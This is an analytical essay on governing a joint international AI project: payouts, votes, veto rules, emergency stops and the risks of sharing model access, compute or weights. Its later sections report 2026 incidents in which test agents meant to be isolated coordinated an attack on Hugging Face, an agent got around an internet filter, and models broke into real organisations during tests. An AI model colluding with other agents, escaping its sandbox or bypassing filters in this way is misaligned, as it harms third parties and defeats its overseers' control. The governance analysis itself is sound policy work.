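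Iran's stake in Eurodif is the most instructive case because Iran bought a share of a strategic technology's output. Eurodif was a French-led consortium that enriched uranium for nuclear power stations. In 1974 Iran agreed to lend the project $1 billion. It also took 40 percent of Sofidif, a holding company that owned 25 percent of Eurodif, so Iran indirectly held 10 percent. According to the case report *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, this entitled Iran to 10 percent of the enriched uranium from the plant at Tricastin.

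Iran broke the arrangement first, when its new government announced in June 1979, after the revolution, that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would stop buying enriched uranium. Iran wanted its loan back, while French companies wanted compensation for cancelled contracts. Some of these companies tried to seize the repayments that France owed Iran. *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*, put online in 2021, deals with whether they could.

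The dispute lasted 12 years. French officials hoped that settling it would lead Iran to help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*. France repaid $330 million under an agreement that also sent the rest of the dispute to arbitration, as MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987) reported. In 1991 the two foreign ministers were about to sign a final deal when Iran, according to French newspapers, suddenly asked for enriched uranium. The Iranian minister went home without an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*.

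They settled at the end of that year. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for its loan and interest, a return of roughly 3 percent a year, which was well below inflation. France maintained that the uranium contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never delivered fuel to Iran. Iran kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later said that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take any uranium.

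Both sides of the debate can use this story. France eventually repaid the money to a hostile government that had itself walked away from the deal, which is a better result than a 20 percent chance of payment would suggest. But Iran got no uranium when it changed its mind, and its 10 percent stake gave it no way to force delivery. France was also far from overwhelmingly powerful and wanted Iran's help over the hostages, while the winner of an AI race might not need anything from the loser.

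### Prepayment, escrow and shares held abroad

Supporters of payouts can reply that the leader should pay before it wins, so that the rival doesn't have to trust it. But the leader can pay only from what it has now. In Powell's model, a state can hand over at most all of today's benefit. If AI later made the leader ten times richer, a full year of its present income would equal only a tenth of its yearly income then. Paying early also requires the leader to trust the rival, which could spend the money on racing.

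With escrow, a third party holds the money and releases it when the rival has met its obligations. This works if the winner can't coerce the third party and if the assets keep their value whatever the winner does. Gold and other countries' government bonds might keep their value, but nobody could set aside enough of them to match 30 percent of the gains from superintelligence. Shares in the winning company could grow to be worth that much, but their value would still depend on the courts and government of the host state.

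Keeping the shares abroad doesn't solve this, because the company's data centres, staff and income would remain where they were. The country where the shares are held could also freeze them. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. A Chinese official deciding where to keep a trillion-dollar claim on an American AI company would presumably take that into account.

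These methods could still make a moderate payout believable. A winner that depended on foreign trade would risk losing it by confiscating foreigners' property, and shareholders could collect dividends before the race ended. These methods would do little against a winner so powerful that it no longer needed trade or a good reputation.

### What a vote could add

An advantage of a vote over a payout is that the rival can use it before the balance of power changes, while it could still restart its own programme. If the leader ignored the vote at that stage, the rival would immediately stop holding back, whereas a leader that refuses to pay after winning may lose nothing.

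Some early decisions could also bind the winner later. Forethought's draft treaty would have the members agree on principles that keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If the system reliably followed them, it might refuse to help the host state cheat its partners, which would make the original promise more believable than any contract could. But this assumes that developers can make a very capable system follow such principles, and that the host state can't retrain it once it has the weights and enough chips.

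A right to stop could help by slowing the shift in power. In Powell's example, a sudden rise from a 50 to a 95 percent chance of winning makes bargaining fail. Three rises of 15 points each would stay below the 25-point threshold for failure, so the two sides could renegotiate after each one. The pauses would have to be long enough for governments to reach new agreements, which could take many months.

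Fearon mentions a more direct remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its strength. When a European power gained territory, it sometimes let the others make matching gains so that they had less reason to attack. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models this idea with two states that bargain over both a territory and the military resources that decide who would win a war. In the basic version, war never happens, however large the expected shift in power, because the rising state can give up enough resources to make its promise believable.

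Chadefaux gives many examples of states that bargained over power, such as the American and Soviet agreement of 1987 to limit intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In another example, France pulled its troops back 10 kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, but the two countries were at war within days. Chadefaux's basic model assumes that military resources have no other use, which is plainly false of AI chips. Chadefaux also shows that bargaining can fail when there are more than two parties or when one state values the future more than the other.

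Powell also warns that the transfer itself may be too large. States can keep adjusting their terms if a concession raises the recipient's chance of winning in small steps, but if it causes a big jump, the side making the concession may prefer to fight. Compute can change hands gradually, but a copy of a frontier model's weights arrives all at once.

The states in Chadefaux's model hand over military capability. A vote is equivalent only if it controls something the leader needs, as it sometimes does inside countries. Chadefaux cites research on rulers who made their promises believable by accepting a representative parliament or extending the right to vote, which gave weaker groups a say in later decisions.

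Intelsat is an example involving states. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States obtained favourable terms in 1964, including 60.1 percent of the votes, in return for a commitment to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969. The agreement that came into force in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

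The United States thus kept its promise even though doing so meant giving up control, and its partners already had votes when the time came to keep it. But even with satellites, the United States still needed those partners. Other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and the United States wanted their support in the Cold War. The Soviet Union, its most important rival, stayed out.

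### Power-sharing after civil wars

More systematic evidence comes from civil wars. A rebel army that disarms faces much the same problem as a state that gives up its AI programme, because the government may grow stronger and then break its promises. Many peace agreements include power-sharing to reduce this risk.

Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie, in *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), studied 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. They recorded whether each settlement shared or divided power in four areas:

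- politics, for example through guaranteed seats in government
- territory, through regional autonomy
- the military, for example by bringing rebels into the army
- the economy, through rules on who gets which resources

Peace was more likely to last when a settlement covered more of these areas.

A signed agreement may never take effect, so in *From Words to Deeds* (2008), Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson examined whether parties kept the promises they made in peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Peace was more likely to last where the parties had carried out military and territorial provisions. Political provisions, such as seats in government, had no clear effect. They argue that giving up troops or territory shows a party is serious because it is a large sacrifice, while a seat in government is a smaller concession.

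The civil-war research weakens the case for giving rivals only a vote. In the agreements that lasted, the weaker side often gained places for its soldiers in the national army or control of a region. The nearest equivalents in AI are chips and model weights. A seat on the board of a frontier project looks more like the agreements' political provisions, for which the evidence is weakest. So the research mainly supports sharing control of chips and weights, which also creates a danger of proliferation.

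It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to AI. Warring parties that already trust each other a little may be both more likely to sign fuller agreements and less likely to fight again, in which case the agreements themselves did less to prevent war than they appear to have done. Thirty-eight settlements is also a small sample for separating the effects of four kinds of power-sharing. Foreign peacekeepers often help to enforce a settlement after a civil war, but nobody could send peacekeepers to make the United States or China honour an AI agreement. A copy of a frontier model may also be out of date within months, whereas a region or an army unit keeps its value for years.

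Voting rights also need protection from whoever holds the data centres. Forethought worries that the United States could seize full control of them after the joint project creates AGI, and proposes shared kill switches and divided model weights as safeguards. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* instead proposes outside pressure, with European states announcing in advance, in deliberately ambiguous terms, what would trigger a response.

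Without such protection, a rival should discount a vote on decisions after the race as heavily as a payout. If it sees a 20 percent chance that a victorious leader will pay, it has little reason to think the same leader is more likely to accept being outvoted. The vote is worth most during development, when the leader still has reason to respect it but may also need to make safety decisions quickly.

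## Whether vetoes would stall urgent safety decisions

A veto over starting a training run favours caution, but a veto over halting one lets a single member keep a dangerous run going. If a test showed that a model in training could break into computers outside its data centre, a member that thought the test was flawed could block a halt for weeks.

Some safety measures require action, such as patching a released model, withdrawing it from customers or punishing a member that trains in secret. A rule that requires broad consent for every action would block these measures along with reckless launches.

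### What each extra veto costs

The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the standard theory in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A proposal passes only if every veto player prefers it to what will happen if nothing changes. Adding a veto player therefore never widens the range of changes that could pass, and usually narrows it, especially if the newcomer wants something very different from the others.

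Suppose a project's speed runs from 0 (stopped) to 10 (as fast as possible), and each member prefers whichever speed is closest to its own ideal. The project is running at 8 when a test goes badly. The host state now wants a speed of 3, and could choose it if it had sole control. If a second member with an ideal of 6 has a veto, the host can't slow the project below 4, because the second member would rather stay at 8. If a third member wants 9 and also has a veto, the project can't slow down at all.

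But suppose the failed test had stopped the project automatically. All three members would prefer some progress to none, and they could agree to restart at any speed up to 6, the fastest the host would accept. With the same preferences as before, the cautious member now has the stronger position.

Tsebelis tested the theory in a 1999 article on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws. This is good evidence of gridlock in ordinary politics, but weaker evidence about emergencies, when people who usually disagree may want the same thing. But the United States and China are further apart than most coalition partners, so they may find it harder to agree even in an emergency.

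### What extra vetoes prevent

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the opposite danger in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When several people can each take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, and that person is often the one who has made the largest mistake.

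Suppose that releasing a certain model would be harmful, and that each of nine parties independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If any of them can release it alone, the chance that at least one does is 61 percent. If a single party controls the model, the chance is 10 percent. If a second party has to approve the release too, it falls to 1 percent.

Vetoes also block good decisions. If a release would be beneficial and each party independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly opposing it, two parties with vetoes would block it 19 percent of the time, and nine would block it 61 percent of the time. So a veto makes most sense where wrongly approving something is much worse than wrongly blocking it. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case, since nobody can recall them, while a project that wrongly delays publication can still publish later.

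These figures assume that the parties make their mistakes independently. Two governments that rely on the same company's tests may both miss the same flaw, so the second approval adds little. A rival with its own analysts might be a better check than a close ally because it has less reason to trust the developer. But it also has more reason to block a harmless model in order to catch up.

### Who could block whom in an "Intelsat for AGI"

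Forethought's plan for a joint project, "Intelsat for AGI", gives enough detail to work out who could block which decisions. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and outside countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote.

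Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Forethought counts deploying a model, releasing its weights and enforcing the project's agreements as major decisions. Pausing a training run isn't on the list, so it would presumably need only a simple majority.

| Decision | What it takes | Who can block it |
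|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Simple majority | The United States |
| Deploy a model | Two thirds of votes and six founders | The United States, or any four founders |
| Release the weights | Two thirds of votes and six founders | The United States, or any four founders |
| Punish a member for breaking the rules | Two thirds of votes and six founders | The United States, or any four founders |
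| Switch off the data centres | Apparently any one founder | Nobody |

The United States can block every vote because the others never hold more than 48 percent. Four of the smaller founders can block a major decision even if they hold only about 7.5 percent of the equity between them. A single smaller founder can't block anything by voting.

These vetoes favour caution on deployment and the release of weights. Four worried governments could keep a dangerous model off the market, and the United States could stop a training run in minutes without consulting anyone. But the other eight couldn't outvote the United States if it wanted to continue the run. It could also block any punishment for its own violations, and four founders could do the same for one another.

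The other founders' only remaining remedy would be the shared kill switches, which the leaders of every founding country could use. Forethought proposes the switches as a safeguard against an American takeover and doesn't say whether a founder could also use them if it thought a training run was unsafe.

The rules are also unclear about repairs. If a patched model counts as a new deployment, four founders could block the patch and leave customers with the flawed version. Engineers who needed the divided weights to fix a fault would also have to wait, because decrypting the weights would require at least six founding governments to agree.

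The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the requirement for six founders. Without it, if only the founders had bought equity and the share reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 percent, and could make every major decision alone. It would lose that power only when other countries had bought more than 11 percent of the equity, and would keep it indefinitely if companies bought the shares instead. The omission may be an oversight, since the draft is a plain-English sketch.

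Intelsat's original 1964 agreement limited how long members could block some decisions. Forethought explains that fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so at least some European members had to agree. For decisions on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, this extra share fell to 8.5 percent if the members hadn't agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay a launch for two months but couldn't prevent it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

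### Nine founders and one hour

Suppose a danger is obvious and each of the nine founders has an 80 percent chance of answering an emergency call within an hour. The chance that at least six answer in time is 91 percent, but the chance that all nine do is only 13 percent (0.8 to the ninth power), so a rule requiring unanimity would usually fail to produce a decision within the hour.

A major decision under Forethought's rules requires the United States to be one of the six, which lowers the chance from 91 percent to 75 percent. If everyone who missed the first call has another 80 percent chance of answering in the second hour, the overall chance rises to 96 percent. Waiting for six founders would be a serious problem if the emergency developed in minutes, but much less of one if it developed over several days.

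Disagreement among founders would probably delay a stop more than absent founders would. If the evidence is unclear and each founder that answers has an even chance of supporting a stop, at least six of the nine would support one within the first hour only 10 percent of the time. Even if all nine eventually answered, at least six would support it only 25 percent of the time.

Letting any founder order a stop alone prevents vetoes from delaying it but causes more false alarms. If each of the nine founders independently orders a mistaken stop in 2 percent of years, at least one will do so in about 17 percent of years (1 minus 0.98 to the ninth power). This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because the founder most inclined to stop decides for everyone.

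| Founders needed to order a stop | Stop within an hour if the danger is obvious | Stop within an hour if the evidence is unclear | Years with a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | More than 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 17 percent |
| Two | More than 99.9 percent | 93 percent | At most 1.3 percent |
| Six | 91 percent | 10 percent | Almost none |
| Nine | 13 percent | 0.03 percent | Almost none |

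Requiring two founders looks like the best compromise in this example. They could act almost as quickly as one, and the rate of false stops would fall by more than 90 percent. The 1.3 percent figure is an upper limit because it counts every year in which two founders make mistakes, even if the mistakes are months apart.

These calculations all assume that the founders answer, judge and make mistakes independently, which is unlikely. Five of the nine already share intelligence closely and could all believe the same faulty report. If all nine always made the same mistakes together, false stops would happen in 2 percent of years however many signatures were required. A cyberattack could also cut off several governments at once. And a member that secretly wanted to slow the project down would choose its false alarms carefully rather than make them by mistake.

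Shutting down models over a false alarm could itself be dangerous if hospitals or power grids came to depend on them, or if the project was using them to defend against an attack. In those cases, an emergency rule might have to switch off the new model but leave an older, approved one running.

### Vetoes that protect violators

In June 1946, at the start of nuclear diplomacy, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority to control all dangerous atomic activity. He demanded that no state be able to use a veto to protect itself from punishment for breaking the rules, but he didn't propose to abolish the veto for other matters.

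The Soviet Union rejected the American plan. Most UN members at the time were friendly to the United States, so Soviet leaders expected to lose any vote on whether they had cheated. They also wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, while the plan would have let it keep them until the controls were working. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it never took effect.

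Removing the veto probably wouldn't have achieved much. Dean Acheson, whose committee had prepared the ground for the plan, thought the clause added nothing because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. The same objection applies to a frontier AI project, where eight smaller founders could win the legal right to punish the United States but still have no safe way to do it.

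In the Security Council, a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. The Soviet Union and Russia have cast more than 120 vetoes, and the United States more than 80. On 25 February 2022, the day after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution that deplored the invasion and called for Russian troops to withdraw, though eleven members voted in favour. The General Assembly condemned the invasion five days later by 141 votes to 5, but it could only make recommendations.

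The UN Security Council can act within hours when no permanent member objects. On 25 June 1950, the day North Korea invaded the South, it called for a withdrawal, and two days later it recommended military help for South Korea. It could act only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings.

The great powers would probably not have joined the UN without vetoes, so a Security Council without them might have acted quickly but on behalf of far fewer important states. Similarly, a rival that could be outvoted on everything might prefer to stay out of an AI agreement and keep racing.

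Vetoes can also keep sanctions in place. In August 1990 the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto, and the main sanctions lasted until 2003. Because of such cases, the Council later set some sanctions to expire unless it voted to renew them.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same effect deliberately. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any party to the deal could complain that Iran was seriously violating it. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. Russia therefore could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed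 that this was legal.

An AI agreement could treat its members the same way. If inspectors reported a secret training run, the suspected member would automatically lose access to the project's models after a fixed time unless the others voted to excuse it. This would deal with Baruch's problem without abolishing anyone's veto, though 30 days would be far too long for some AI emergencies.

### How quickly anyone acted in 2026

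On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and their attack lasted until 13 July. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

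Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week. No foreign government had a veto over OpenAI, and the company could have stopped the agents if it had known what they were doing. A vote of nine governments might have taken an hour or two, whereas OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack.

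On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A single controller can evidently stop a great deal of work within days once it notices a problem and wants to act.

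The American and Chinese governments moved more slowly on a much simpler task, setting up a channel for AI warnings. The United States had proposed the channel by 21 September, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The two governments announced on 26 September that they had agreed to set it up, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In mid-November it still wasn't operational, according to VOA (2026), which cited Reuters. Senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly instead.

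The channel may have started working since then, but the available reports don't confirm it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's 20 November description of the Shenzhen summit's results but doesn't mention the channel. The next round of the two countries' AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from 聯合新聞網.

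This channel would only carry warnings and would give neither country a veto. If two governments need more than seven weeks to set up a way of telling each other about an accident, they are unlikely to improvise a joint decision during one. Members of a joint project would need to set up and test their emergency procedures before training began. The delay in setting up the channel doesn't show how quickly members could vote once those procedures existed.

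A single controller may also be unwilling to stop. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that after agreeing to the channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the Shenzhen summit he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, but also said that people had to watch the technology carefully. If a president with these views had sole control of a frontier project, he could stop it faster without foreign vetoes, but only if he wanted to. If another government had the right to order a halt, it could do so even if he didn't want one.

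### Acting first and voting later

An agreement can let one person stop a dangerous system first and justify the decision afterwards. American nuclear regulation has a similar rule. In an emergency, a nuclear power station's staff may depart from the conditions of its licence without waiting for the regulator's permission, if they have to do so immediately to protect the public. A licensed senior operator must approve the step, and the station has to inform the regulator as soon as practical, normally within an hour.

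Each founder of an AI project could appoint officers with the same kind of authority and keep one on duty at all times. If each officer had a 99 percent chance of answering within an hour, instead of 80 percent, all nine would answer within that hour 91 percent of the time. But they would still have to agree on what they were seeing. An officer who had to call a president before acting would also save little time.

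The founders would also need to define an emergency in advance. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" for the US-China channel would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end. Vague answers would do more harm in a project whose officers could shut down data centres. Forethought's draft treaty includes a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety rules for developing more capable models, which members would approve by a two-thirds vote. Members could use this policy to list test results that would automatically stop a training run, so that they held the difficult vote months before an emergency.

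If a model already in use had a fault, an officer could have the power to restore the last version the members had approved. Customers then wouldn't keep using the faulty model while members voted on whether a new patch was safe. If the older version had the same fault, the officer would have to switch off both.

Putting an expiry date on each stop limits the damage from false alarms. If nine founders each order a false stop in 2 percent of years, the project can expect 0.18 false stops a year. It would lose about 13 hours of work a year if each stop lasted three days, and almost 11 days a year if each lasted 60 days, like a deadlock under the old Intelsat rules. A short limit also makes the power to order stops less useful to a rival that wants time to catch up, especially if a founder loses the right to act alone after ordering a stop that reviewers judge unfounded.

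If every stop ended after three days, a host state that wanted to continue a dangerous run could simply wait. If a stop lasted until two thirds of the members voted to lift it, a minority could keep the project closed indefinitely and demand concessions. One compromise would let a single founder stop a run for three days and any four founders extend the stop for a month. After that, the rest could overrule them. Four founders can already block a model's release under Forethought's rules. If each founder had an even chance of being convinced by the evidence after three days, at least four of the nine would support an extension about 75 percent of the time.

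Time limits also need someone to enforce them. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval generally has to withdraw them after 60 days. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations over Libya past that limit, arguing that they didn't amount to "hostilities". A host state could similarly argue that a training run it had restarted was only a test, and the other founders could do little unless they could stop the machines without the host's help.

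## Whether access, compute and weights would spread dangerous capability

If a member of a joint project can't enforce its vote, it may ask for something that works without the host's cooperation, such as its own chips or a copy of the weights. Dennis and colleagues say that recipients of shared AI might misuse it, for instance to spy on their own citizens or develop biological weapons, and might also become stronger competitors at the frontier. Dennis and colleagues think the harm could outweigh the international benefits. The risk from sharing access, compute or weights depends mainly on how much of the recipient's use the giver can still see and stop.

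### What the strongest models could do

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, according to *Path to Astra*. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, this level is for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

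In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" working on biological or chemical weapons. But it judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for helping to create novel ones.

Both companies were judging their own products, and outsiders can't easily check the results. If Anthropic is right, though, "well-resourced" matters for a bargain between states, because a government with its own laboratories is about as well-resourced as a threat actor can be. It may also already have a weapons programme and need the model less than a smaller group that stole a copy.

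### Access

Sharing access leaves the owner with more control than sharing compute or weights. For frontier systems, Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with "structured access", through an interface that also limits how far customers can change the model's behaviour. But Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that revealing more about a powerful model, such as its internal reasoning, might make it easier to get around the safeguards.

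Access can end within a day. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic decided it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It had done so by the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

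Anthropic had earlier given Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the American company Cisco was among those that kept access, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost it. If an agency of America's allies can lose access like this, China would have little reason to rely on it.

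Restricting a model to approved users doesn't always keep others out. In April 2026 a small group on the chat platform Discord gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One member was an Anthropic contractor with valid credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The group located the model partly through information leaked in a breach of another company, Mercor. It reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

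Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating the report that unauthorized users had accessed Mythos. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* reports that the company said it had no evidence that the access went beyond one outside supplier's systems. The group apparently used the model without obtaining its weights, so Anthropic could shut it out by changing the credentials. But these were hobbyists, and they got in within a day. A foreign intelligence service would presumably be more skilled and less likely to reveal its access.

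### Accidents during testing

Giving outside testers access has also led to accidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The incidents went back to April. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public code library, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

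In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that in September the company disclosed a fourth case in which a model had entered other people's systems without permission.

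These testers were presumably trying to make AI safer, so checking a recipient's intentions isn't enough. A hacking test needs a network that looks real to the model but has no route to real computers, and one wrong setting can open such a route. OpenAI's test led to the attack on Hugging Face, so developers make this kind of mistake too. But if nine governments each ran their own tests, somebody could get the settings wrong in nine more places.

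Stopping outside tests could hold back safety research. Kembery and colleagues point out that safety researchers need a good deal of access to do useful work, and that delaying their research could make later models more dangerous. A joint project could reduce the danger of giving access by having all its members test the model at one well-isolated site. Members would still have to trust that the host had given them the real model.

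### Learning from the answers

A customer can train a model to imitate a strong one without breaking into any system or seeing the strong model's weights. This technique, called distillation, involves sending the strong model a very large number of questions and training the other model on its answers.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They also said that by mid-2026 Z.AI had used answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its own models'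 reasoning.

The companies got around regional restrictions by using resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from and spread them over many accounts. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user might also reach. The agencies recommend looking for other signs, such as accounts that are active around the clock or that reach their usage limit as soon as they are opened. A developer could then send suspicious customers to a weaker model without telling them.

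Such checks can't catch everything. Imitators have also bought records of other people's conversations with the models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), and the accounts in those cases belong to real customers with ordinary purposes.

It is hard to say how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called it the core of the companies' development strategy, but the agencies work for a government that is competing with China, and China rejects the accusation. The companies also do their own research. Still, the advisory gives a reason to doubt that access is fully reversible, because a company that loses its account keeps the answers it has collected and any model it has trained on them.

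Official access might add little to what a rival can learn if the owner monitors and caps it, since imitators already reach American models through the grey market. The rival wouldn't need resellers, but the owner would know which requests came from it and could limit the total. The owner could also refuse the long technical exchanges that are most useful for training. Unlimited access could teach the rival more.

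### Compute

Rented machines that run a hospital's software one month could train a model for hacking the next. Dennis and colleagues suggest cloud providers could watch for this by classifying their customers' workloads.

To a compute provider, training a model tends to look different from ordinary use. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks. Serving users involves many short, separate jobs that rise and fall with demand. But the difference has become less clear, because a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. A customer could also divide a training run among several providers so that none of them saw the whole.

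When chips are on a recipient's own territory, the giver depends on inspections or the recipient's word unless the hardware can enforce limits by itself. Such hardware still needs substantial further research, according to Dennis and colleagues.

Chinese companies that American export controls barred from buying advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. Under earlier official guidance, renting out computing capacity didn't count as an export because the provider wasn't sending the customer anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

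A new rule, effective from 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries, including Russia. The limit equals the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

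For training a frontier model, 750 chips isn't many. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 750 of them at 40 percent of maximum speed would do about 3 × 10^17. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The 750 chips would need a little over two years to match that, and today's frontier models presumably took far more computing. But 750 chips are plenty for running a finished model, making an existing one better at hacking or training a small imitator, so the rule does more to prevent frontier training than to prevent misuse.

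The limit applies to linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting the chips among several sites that work as one pool. A supplier also can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. A foreign data centre needs new authorisation if it starts using them to serve a Chinese company above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

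The rule also addresses diversion, in which a buyer passes chips on to somebody who couldn't have bought them directly. It requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are described in the rule as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and adds a requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Singapore and the Emirates are covered even though, as VOA reported, they were among nine partners that signed an American-led declaration against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that same week.

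It is too early to know how well the rule works. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the agency behind the rule had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought the law needed changing first.

The rule would help the government bargain with China. The government will consider licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so it could offer rented compute as part of a deal and refuse new licences if China broke the deal. The rule should also make payouts somewhat safer, because a rival with plenty of cash now has fewer ways to spend it on American chips.

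### Weights

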